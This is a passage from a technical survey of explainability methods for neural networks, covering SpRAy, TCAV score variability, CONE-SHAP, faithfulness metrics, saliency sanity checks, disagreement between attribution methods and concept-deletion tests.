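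The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heat maps, so this example isn't the best evidence for SpRAy, though it is often the one people remember. Stronger evidence came from a deep network they had fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC, which recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the borders to make each picture square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all twenty classes by hand. After SpRAy revealed it, they changed the padding and found that this strongly affected the network's output.

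The source tag appeared in two clusters because its position differed between portrait and landscape photographs. SpRAy compares where the relevance falls, so it can split one cue into two strategies. It could presumably also merge two cues that occur in the same place, such as a tag and a patch of grass in the same corner.

Clustering also makes averages more useful. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to classifiers of brain scans and computed a mean heat map for each cluster. For the ships, an auditor would learn much more from separate averages for the sails and the wheelhouses than from the overall average.

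### Turning a class into one number

TCAV reduces a class to a single figure, the share of its images whose sensitivity $S(x)$ to the concept is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in the class}}.$$

A score near 1 suggests that the concept favours the class, a score near 0 that it counts against the class, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect.

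The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose that 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a sensitivity to "striped" of +0.001 and the other ten have a sensitivity of −5. The TCAV score is 0.9, so stripes seem to favour "zebra" almost everywhere. But the mean sensitivity is

$$\frac{90 \times 0.001 + 10 \times (-5)}{100} \approx -0.5.$$

The mean is also misleading, because it suggests a moderate negative effect that none of the photographs shows. A histogram of the hundred sensitivities would show both groups.

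Kim and colleagues mention the option of a measure that accounts for magnitude. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for estimating how concepts affect language models, cites this remark and uses the raw sensitivities instead of the count.

The statistical test that Kim and colleagues recommend doesn't solve the problem. They train the concept vector typically 500 times, each time against a new batch of random pictures, and then test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. The concept may fail the test if the ninety tiny sensitivities keep changing sign from run to run, but it passes if they stay at +0.001.

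*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of the concept vector falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. The variance of the sensitivities falls in the same way, but the TCAV score may keep varying between runs however large $N$ is. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach different conclusions about the same concept.

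This happens because of images whose true sensitivity is zero. With more random pictures, the estimate for such an image gets closer to zero, but it still falls on one side or the other, so its vote remains a coin toss. The votes aren't independent either, since every image in a run shares one concept vector. If the ninety zebra photographs have similar gradients, a small error in the vector could turn all ninety negative together and take the score from 0.9 to 0. (More random pictures would eventually fix that case, because +0.001 isn't quite zero.)

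The usual remedy is to average the score over several runs, each with its own random pictures. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that splitting a fixed supply of pictures makes each vector noisier. They recommend training one vector on all the pictures and replacing the yes-or-no votes with graded ones:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right).$$

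Here $m$ is the number of images, $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation that noise in the concept vector causes in image $i$'s sensitivity, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under the paper's assumptions, which include normally distributed noise, each vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive.

If $\tau_i$ is 0.01 for every zebra photograph, the ninety votes fall from 1 to $\Phi(0.1)$, or about 0.54, and the other ten stay at practically 0. The class score drops from 0.9 to about 0.49, which describes the ninety photographs better but makes the concept look as if it doesn't matter. The score still doesn't show how strongly the concept affects the other ten, whose votes would also be practically 0 if their sensitivity were −0.05 instead of −5, because graded votes measure how confident one can be about the direction of an effect.

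Calling a TCAV score "global" can also overstate its scope, because the score covers only the images of one class, at one layer, for one set of example images. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that concept vectors can be inconsistent across layers and can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

### When a class score doesn't fit the image

In *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) object that ACE and similar methods give a concept the same importance for every image in a class, even images that don't contain it. For example, a network may rely on steering wheels to recognise cars, but many photographs of cars don't show one.

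Their alternative, CONE-SHAP, starts from clusters of image segments like ACE's but scores each segment in each photograph before it scores the class. A segment's score approximates its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of each player's share of a joint result. Here the players are segments, and a segment's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the class score when it joins different groups of other segments. With over a hundred segments in an image, there are far too many groups to try, so Li and colleagues consider only segments that touch the one being scored or belong to the same concept, and they sample five of these.

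For one photograph of a jeep, the front window was the most important concept, with a score of 0.49. In another, where the front window wasn't visible, the body of the jeep was the most important.

To score a concept for the whole class, Li and colleagues average the contributions of all the segments that belong to that concept. This average measures how much the concept matters where it appears, but not how often it appears. Suppose a steering wheel contributes 4 in each of 5 car photographs, and a tyre contributes 1 in each of 50. The steering wheel has the higher average, 4 against 1, but the tyre contributes more in total, 50 against 20. Neither ranking is wrong, but an auditor looking for the network's most common strategy would want the total.

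Li and colleagues tested the class rankings on twenty random ImageNet classes. They removed the highest-ranked concepts from the images, which should reduce the network's accuracy, and separately added only those concepts, which should restore it.

| How concepts are ranked | Accuracy after removing the top concept | After removing the top five | With only the top five added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 61.0% | 17.9% | 48.6% |
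| Effect of removing a segment by itself | 34.6% | 8.4% | 61.4% |
| CONE-SHAP | 34.2% | 4.7% | 67.8% |

Most of the improvement over ACE came from measuring the effect of removing a segment. The more complex Shapley calculation added little for the top concept and somewhat more for the top five. The comparison also favours both alternatives to ACE, because their scores come from removing segments and the test removes segments too.

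### Summarising the units

The methods so far summarise how inputs affect a prediction, but others summarise what the network's units respond to. Network Dissection's label for a unit is already a summary of many inputs, since the overlap score adds up pixels over a whole probe dataset. Bau and colleagues also summarise across units by counting how many units in a layer match a concept, or how many different concepts the layer's units match.

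These counts can differ a lot. A layer with forty detectors for "striped" has as many detectors as a layer with one detector for each of forty concepts, but it matches only one concept. Neither count uses the class scores, and neither does the overlap score they are based on.

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues group channels without a list of concepts. They cut each image into square patches, run the patches through the network, and record the position of the patch that activates each channel most. Each position is two numbers, so a hundred images give each channel a list of two hundred numbers. Channels with similar lists form a group, so channels that respond most strongly to the muzzle across many pictures of dogs end up together.

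This method uses far more information than one image could supply, but it shares a weakness with SpRAy. A channel that responds to fur colour and one that responds to nose shape might always peak on the same patch, and the method would then treat them as one concept.

Saini and Papalexakis summarise each factor in their coupled factorisation by adding the images' weights within each class. The total is ambiguous in the same way as the car example, because a few images with large weights can produce the same total as many with small ones.

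### The disputed crosses

On the ordinary meaning of "collective analysis of inputs", several of the crosses in that row of Saini and Papalexakis's property table look wrong.

| Method | Does it make a statement about many inputs? | Does it group or compare whole inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME by itself | No | No |
| LIME with submodular pick | Yes, through selected examples | No |
| ACE | Yes, about a class | No, it groups fragments of images |
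| Network Dissection | Yes, about units over a probe dataset | No |
| SpRAy | Yes, about the strategies behind a class | Yes, by their heat maps |
| Saini and Papalexakis's factorisation | Yes | Yes, by their weights on the factors |

ACE has the clearest case for a tick because it ranks concepts for a class. The table gives it a tick only for individual analysis, which is the reverse of what Li and colleagues say about it. LIME's cross is hard to justify for text but easier to defend for images, because submodular pick was never fully defined for them.

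Saini and Papalexakis probably meant something narrower by "collective analysis". They describe their aim as placing inputs, neurons and pixels in one shared space, where a user can see which inputs the network treats alike. If that is what they meant, all three crosses are correct, but the row adds little to the table's last row, "analysis of representation space". SpRAy, which had grouped whole inputs a year earlier, would have been a closer comparison on this point than any method they included.

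### Testing a summary

A summary can be wrong even if every explanation behind it is right, so it needs its own tests. The simplest test estimates how much the summary could vary with the sample of inputs. If a TCAV score of 0.9 comes from 100 randomly chosen images, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about ±0.06. With 20 images, it is about ±0.13. This calculation treats the concept vector as fixed, whereas the test by Kim and colleagues varies the vector and keeps the class's images the same. A full check would therefore resample both.

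Splitting the inputs into subgroups can reveal that an effect reverses between them. Suppose stripes raise the zebra score in 76 of 80 photographs from the savannah and in 2 of 20 from zoos. The class score is 0.78, but the score is 0.95 for the savannah photographs and 0.10 for the zoo photographs. It is hard to know which subgroups to try, though clustering can suggest some, as it did with the aeroplanes.

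One can also choose explanations on one set of inputs and test them on another. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) did this for a variant of LIME whose explanations are rules. It selected rules on validation data, then measured their coverage and precision on test data. Rules chosen by submodular pick covered many more inputs than randomly selected rules at the same precision.

Evaluators can also use a dataset in which the right answer is known. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) used FunnyBirds, a controlled dataset in which the tested concepts are the only valid features, so their TCAV scores should be far from 0.5. For two of three networks, the usual concept vectors, taken from a classifier's boundary, gave scores that understated the network's dependence on the concepts. Vectors fitted to the pattern of activations gave the expected scores for all three.

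Stability alone doesn't make a score reliable. *Cause and Effect* (2021) trained a network on captioned pictures in which no dog had the caption "cat". The sensitivity of the "dog" output to that caption, measured as a derivative, was still positive for every image tested, which would make the TCAV score 1. The paper concludes that such derivatives are unreliable. The network might really respond that way to a combination it never saw in training, but a user who took the score as a fact about how the network tells dogs from cats would be misled.

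No one seems to have published a count of how often researchers run these checks. Most of the studies above run one or two, and the routine test for TCAV covers only the choice of random pictures.

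## Whether explanations that score input features are faithful

A summary built from heat maps or LIME weights is only useful if the individual scores describe the network accurately. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use "faithfulness" in this sense, for one input at a time, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. An evaluator can check a local surrogate, such as LIME's linear model, by comparing its outputs with the network's on inputs near the original. But an attribution is only a list of numbers, so the evaluator first has to decide what a score of 0.3 for a patch implies about the network's output when that patch is altered.

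Checking a method's mathematical properties isn't enough to show that its explanations are faithful. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that a map with the same score for every pixel satisfies several proposed axioms for explanations. Researchers also usually have no correct map to compare an explanation with. Tomsett and colleagues tried to make some using very simple models, but the results didn't carry over to more complex ones. Most metrics therefore alter the input and check whether the network's output changes as the explanation implies.

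### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let $s(x)$ be the network's score for the class it predicts for input $x$, and let $\phi$ be the attributions, one per feature. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the changes that the attributions predict with the changes that occur:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\left[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\right].$$

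The evaluator draws $I$, a change to the input, from a chosen distribution $\mu$. The term $\phi^{\top} I$ is the predicted fall in the score, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Zero is a perfect result.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the other two metrics in 2020, for text classifiers. Both score a rationale $R$, which is a set of words that the explanation presents as important. (To get a rationale from an attribution, one can take its $k$ highest-scoring features.)

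$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

The input $x^{R}$ contains only the words in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ contains the rest. Sufficiency should be low, because the rationale alone should nearly preserve the network's score, and comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the rationale should lower that score.

Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives "wonderful, not boring" a score of 0.9 for "positive", and someone deletes some of the words and runs the classifier again.

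| Words left in the review | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| wonderful, not, boring | 0.9 |
| wonderful | 0.8 |
| not | 0.3 |
| not, boring | 0.7 |
| wonderful, boring | 0.4 |

One explanation has "wonderful" as its rationale and another has "not".

| Rationale | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| not | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |

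"Wonderful" ranks higher on sufficiency and "not" ranks higher on comprehensiveness, with no randomness involved. "Wonderful" is enough by itself for a high score, while "not" does little alone. But deleting "not" leaves "wonderful, boring", while the review keeps most of its score without "wonderful".

To measure infidelity, suppose the evaluator deletes either "wonderful" or "not", with equal probability. The model's output falls by 0.2 and 0.5 respectively, so attributions of 0.2 and 0.5 give a perfect infidelity of zero, and swapping them gives 0.09. Attributions of 2 and 5 rank the words correctly but give about 11.7, because infidelity depends on the size of the attributions and not just their ranking.

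The reversal can also happen without a word like "boring", which counts against the class. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, adding a feature never lowers the score, yet each of three attributions for the same prediction ranks first on a different one of the three metrics.

### The choices behind a metric

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form to show where they differ:

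$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr].$$

For an explanation $e$, the distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The rule $\ell$ determines what counts as agreement between the explanation and the network's response. The operation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. Five of the eight metrics look like this:

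| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts as agreement | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes from a chosen distribution | Predicted fall is close to the actual fall | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with higher total attribution cause larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Large fall | Single comparison |
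| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features replaced, a few more each time | Large fall | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Everything but the rationale deleted | Small fall | Single comparison |

On their account, faithfulness is an incomplete requirement because a list of important words doesn't specify what the explanation should be accurate about. The list could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it, and an evaluator has to choose between these meanings.

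### Masked inputs that resemble nothing in training

All these metrics require removing a feature, but a photograph with grey squares is unlike anything in most training sets. If the zebra score falls when a grey square covers the flank, the cause might be the missing stripes or the square itself. Tomsett and colleagues warn that masking can make the measurement less valid by moving an image off the "data manifold", the region of possible inputs that the network learned to handle. Other researchers recommend masks that are less likely to do this, but nobody can tell in advance which masks those are.

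Masking can also fail to remove the information. If an evaluator replaces every pixel along an edge with the dataset's average colour, the edge is still there with a different contrast. Random colours hide it better but produce a less natural picture.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2019, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator masks the highest-scoring pixels in every training image and trains a new network on the masked images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the pixels carried information that mattered. Masked images now resemble the data the network was trained on. But the new network isn't the one that needed explaining, and ROAR can only score a method over a whole dataset, not a single map. It also takes a lot of computing, and many people who use post-hoc explanations have no way to retrain the model.

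Masking can distort LIME's explanations as well as their evaluation, because LIME's linear model is fitted to the network's outputs on masked copies of the input. If the network reacts oddly to grey patches, LIME may describe that reaction accurately, and a metric that also uses grey patches would give the explanation a good score.

### LIME's variation between runs

Because LIME masks patches at random, its weights vary between runs, and a small example gives an idea of how much. Suppose it fits ten patches to 100 copies, each patch is present in half of them, and the network's probabilities scatter around the linear model with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ignoring the proximity weights, each patch's weight has a standard error of about

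$$0.1\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}} = 0.02,$$

and two runs would typically differ by about 0.03. A patch with a weight of 0.30 would stay at the top, but patches with weights of 0.05 and 0.04 could easily swap places. Patches near the cut-off for inclusion could appear in one explanation and be missing from the next. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found the same instability in SHAP, which scores each feature by its Shapley value. One version, KernelSHAP, estimates those values from masked copies much as LIME does. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, write that, to their knowledge, LIME's software sets aside no masked copies for validation. The linear model can therefore overfit a small sample, and its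 error on those copies would make it look more faithful than it is. Measuring the error on new copies would reveal this.

If no linear model fits the network well near the photograph, giving LIME more altered copies of the photograph doesn't help. Even with a million copies, LIME would return nearly the same poor fit each time it is run.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and compared the maps before and after. A map that shows what the network learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

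The plain gradient changed when layers were randomized, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient backwards, did not change however many layers were randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and GradCAM maps, did not change either. The maps from these last two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network.

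The results for two other methods depended on how one compared the maps. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the image and the baseline. With either method, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, so the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once. They found that multiplying by the input carries the picture's own structure into the map, where a person could mistake it for something the network had learned.

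They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that used the weights to seed a random heat map would also pass, since new weights would give a new map. Failing may not be conclusive either. A map might stay the same because the picture contains only one object to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tries to separate the effect of the model from such confounding factors in the task. In modified versions of the check, using tasks designed for this purpose, Guided Backprop did as well as the plain gradient. This weakens the general case against Guided Backprop, but anyone debugging a particular network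 still needs evidence that the map would change if the network did.

### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these explanations at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared most about which features ranked highest, usually the top five or ten, and then about the features' order and signs.

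The researchers turned these concerns into measures and applied them to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both lists.

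On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, feature agreement was fairly high for a neural network's predictions. This is weak evidence that the explanation methods agree, because the data has only seven features and the comparison used the top five. Any two sets of five must share at least three features, so agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random choices would average 0.71. The rank correlation across all seven features is more informative, and it was negative on multiple predictions for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods.

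For a news article classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Krishna and colleagues suggest that granularity may matter, since the first pair scored superpixels and the second scored single pixels. But the two pairs also consist of different methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether granularity or the choice of methods caused the gap.

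Sampling noise probably explains little of this, because the researchers either ran the sampling methods until more samples made no significant difference or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

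### Why no method is best everywhere

On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Han and colleagues explain this by treating eight methods as ways of fitting a linear model to the network. The methods differ in how they measure the fit and in their neighbourhood, which is the distribution of altered inputs on which they fit the linear model. To alter the inputs, SmoothGrad adds noise, Integrated Gradients scales the whole input towards zero, and LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off.

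The methods give different results even when the model is linear and a linear explanation could be perfect. Take $f(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2$ at the input $(5, 1)$. The gradient is $(2, -3)$, which ranks $x_2$ as more important because a small increase in it changes the output more than the same increase in $x_1$. Gradient × input gives $(10, -3)$, which ranks $x_1$ as more important because it contributes more to the current output of 7. If $x_1$ were −5 instead, its two scores would also have opposite signs. One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues described a conflict of this kind, in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

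Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for non-linear networks. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in the family $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$.

Suppose the network computes $|x|$ for inputs between −1 and 1. The line $g(x) = x$ fits perfectly near $x = 0.5$, but at $x = -1$ it gives −1 while the network gives 1, an error of 2. The best single line for the whole range is flat at 0.5, and even that line is wrong by 0.5 at some inputs.

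An explanation that fails in some neighbourhood may still be useful, because that neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody cares about. Once a user has specified a neighbourhood and a measure of fit, there is a best explanation for it. But evaluators also choose a neighbourhood, and their choice can affect which methods do best. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly change the prediction if the ranking is faithful. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients did best, along with Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. In each case, the best methods were those whose own alterations most resembled the ones used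 in the test.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing methods that exactly recover the network when it is simple enough. For continuous data, this favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, which return the weights $(2, -3)$ in the linear example. But this treats the weights as the right answer, and a user who wants to know how much each feature contributed to the output of 7 would have good reason to prefer $(10, -3)$.

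### What an attribution leaves open about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A rejected applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail completely at this. Both methods are complete, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline distribution $\mu$:

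$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X).$$

Both are also linear in the sense that, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, they give each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how the output would respond to a change in the feature. For a model $f$ with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. If $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 0.5$, the attribution is 0.5, whether the output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 and keeps rising or climbs to 0.8 at $x = 0.7$ and then falls. Increasing the feature beyond 1 would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second. If $f(1)$ equalled $f(0)$, the attribution would be zero, however steep the function was at 1.

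The theorem extends this to many features. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by adjusting the function further from the input, where the baseline has some of its weight. The family of models must be flexible enough to allow this, and neural networks of moderate size are.

Suppose a user has a rule for telling from the attribution whether raising a feature will raise the output. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of being right across all the models where it does, and specificity is the lowest across all those where it doesn't. For every such rule,

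$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and so does just as well.

This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks might not have the awkward shapes used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against heat maps in general, because the features were single pixels and people usually read a heat map by its regions.

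The plain gradient works for this purpose if the change is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model many times. For example, to find out whether a higher credit score would help, one can raise the score and look at the output. In their experiments, 20 such queries per feature gave the correct answers. This approach takes a lot of computation when the question involves many combinations of features, and it answers only questions defined in advance.

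*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more broadly that a local explanation of a complex model gives no tangible information about the decision function unless one also assumes that the function is simple or robust. A developer who publishes heat maps would therefore also have to provide evidence for such an assumption.

### When the metrics disagree

Tomsett and colleagues tested faithfulness metrics on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They scored maps from four methods, with an edge detector as a baseline. For the first metric, they replaced pixels in order from highest-scoring to lowest and averaged the drops in the network's output. For the second, they started with the lowest-scoring pixels, so smaller drops indicated a more faithful map. For the third, they replaced each pixel individually and correlated the drops with the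 pixels' scores.

When the highest-scored pixels were replaced first, gradient × input ranked best if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP ranked best if it was a random colour. Replacing the lowest-scored pixels first reversed the ranking of the methods, with the edge detector among the best and gradient × input last.

The rankings also changed from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods have the same ranking on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, so a method's average score is a poor guide to which method's map to trust on a new image.

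Scores from different metrics were weakly correlated at most. Across images, the correlation between the top-down metric and the one-pixel metric ranged from 0.00 for SHAP maps to 0.34 for maps of the gradient's size. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and one dataset, so they present these results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

Similar disagreement affects explanations that language models write in sentences. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had models write explanations for worked examples, then put those explanations into the prompt to help the same model answer new questions. They ranked the explanations by each of two faithfulness metrics and used those at the top or bottom of each ranking. Across six benchmarks and four models, they report that the metrics could disagree substantially. The choice of metric changed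 which explanations went into the prompt and how much they helped. Using the explanations ranked most faithful improved performance slightly on average but sometimes made it worse.

That experiment can't show which metric is right, because an explanation can improve a prompt without being true of the model. Dhaini and colleagues also used examples that the model had originally got wrong, and had it write new explanations for the correct answers. It is hard to say what these explanations should be faithful to, since the model had given different answers.

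### Faulty metrics or different claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics disagree because they test different claims about the network, not because they are faulty. The film review supports this view, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict there without any measurement error. The linear model also supports it, because two methods rank its features differently and both are right.

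But differences in the claims being tested can't explain every disagreement between metrics. If two metrics are meant to test the same claim and still disagree, at least one of them is faulty. Replacing pixels with average colours and replacing them with random colours are both attempts to remove the pixels' information, yet different explanation methods ranked best under each. Someone who wants to know why a network classified a photograph as a zebra isn't asking for a comparison with average-coloured pixels. Shanklin and colleagues say that the choice of replacement may be part of the claim in some settings and a source of error in others.

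The edge detector's good score is harder to classify, because its map may be accurate about plain areas even though it would be the same for any other network. The detector gives these areas low scores, and replacing one with the average colour often makes little difference to the network's output. Replacing pixels can't show whether a map depends on the network, so an evaluator also needs to test the map by randomising the weights.

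Shanklin and colleagues use a case from lending to examine whether the purpose of an explanation can settle which claim to test. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding them with a form of Shapley value that divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice is meant to explain why the applicant wasn't approved, so someone who only just qualified is a more relevant reference than an ideal customer. The bank's procedure allows this choice, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

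Knowing the purpose of an explanation helps less when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score (the log-odds of default), but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

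Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither. US regulations don't require lenders to select the reasons by a particular method, and Shanklin and colleagues don't propose one.

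## Whether concept-based explanations are faithful

An evaluator can test a heat map by altering the highlighted pixels and running the network again. A concept-based explanation is harder to test. Suppose it gives "stripes" an importance of 0.6 and "grass" 0.3 for the class "zebra". The network has no input called "stripes", so the evaluator first has to decide how these concepts and importances are supposed to produce the zebra score.

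Kumar and Ahuja describe two ways to test whether a concept-based explanation is faithful. One is to delete the most important concepts and measure how much the network's performance drops. The other is to pass the concept scores to a surrogate, a function that approximates the network's output from those scores, and compare the two outputs. Each unsupervised method they reviewed came with its own measure, and nobody had compared the measures.

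### Deleting concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's rankings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They cut each photograph into segments, matched each segment to the most similar ACE concept, and then removed or added concepts in order of importance. After they removed the top five, the network misclassified more than 80 per cent of the photographs it had classified correctly. With only the top five present, the network recovered roughly 80 per cent of its original accuracy.

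Ghorbani and colleagues also scattered fragments of each class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, the network classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly, even though the collages had no animal's outline. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Of the 50 training photographs they checked, 48 contained a jersey.

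These results are good evidence that ACE finds parts of the image that matter. They are weaker evidence about the concepts themselves, because greying out a zebra's flank removes its outline and fur as well as its stripes, and produces a picture unlike the training data.

CRAFT's deletion test takes place inside the network. The method approximates an image's activations by $uV^{\top}$, where $V$ holds the concept directions and $u$ holds the image's score on each concept. To delete "stripes", the evaluator sets that score to zero, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network, $g$. *CRAFT* (2022) measures a concept's importance with a Sobol index, which comes from the statistics of sensitivity analysis. It multiplies the concept scores by random numbers $m$ between 0 and 1 and computes

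$$S_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{m_k}\, g\bigl((u\odot m)V^{\top}\bigr)\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}\, g\bigl((u\odot m)V^{\top}\bigr)}.$$

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every multiplier except concept $k$'s is fixed. If stripes contribute 3 to the class score and grass contributes 1, with no interaction, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance depends on the square of a contribution. *CRAFT* reports that Sobol indices gave better estimates of which concepts mattered in tests on more than 100,000 images.

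Kumar and Ahuja consider all deletion tests unreliable. Nobody knows which baseline value removes a concept completely without disturbing the others, and the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces. Unfamiliar activations are less of a concern just before the final layer, where CRAFT is often applied, because that layer is linear and treats them the same way as familiar ones. But the baseline is still a problem there, since the network may not give an animal without stripes a score of zero for "stripes".

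### Rebuilding the output

ACE discards many image segments, so nobody can reconstruct a prediction from its clusters. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaces the clustering with a factorisation of the activations. Its method, ICE, multiplies the concept scores by the concept directions to approximate the activations, then runs the network's remaining layers on the result.

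They measured how often the rebuilt network predicts the same class as the original, and also the relative error in the score of the correct class:

$$\frac{\sum_i |F(i)-\hat F(i)|}{\sum_i |F(i)|}.$$

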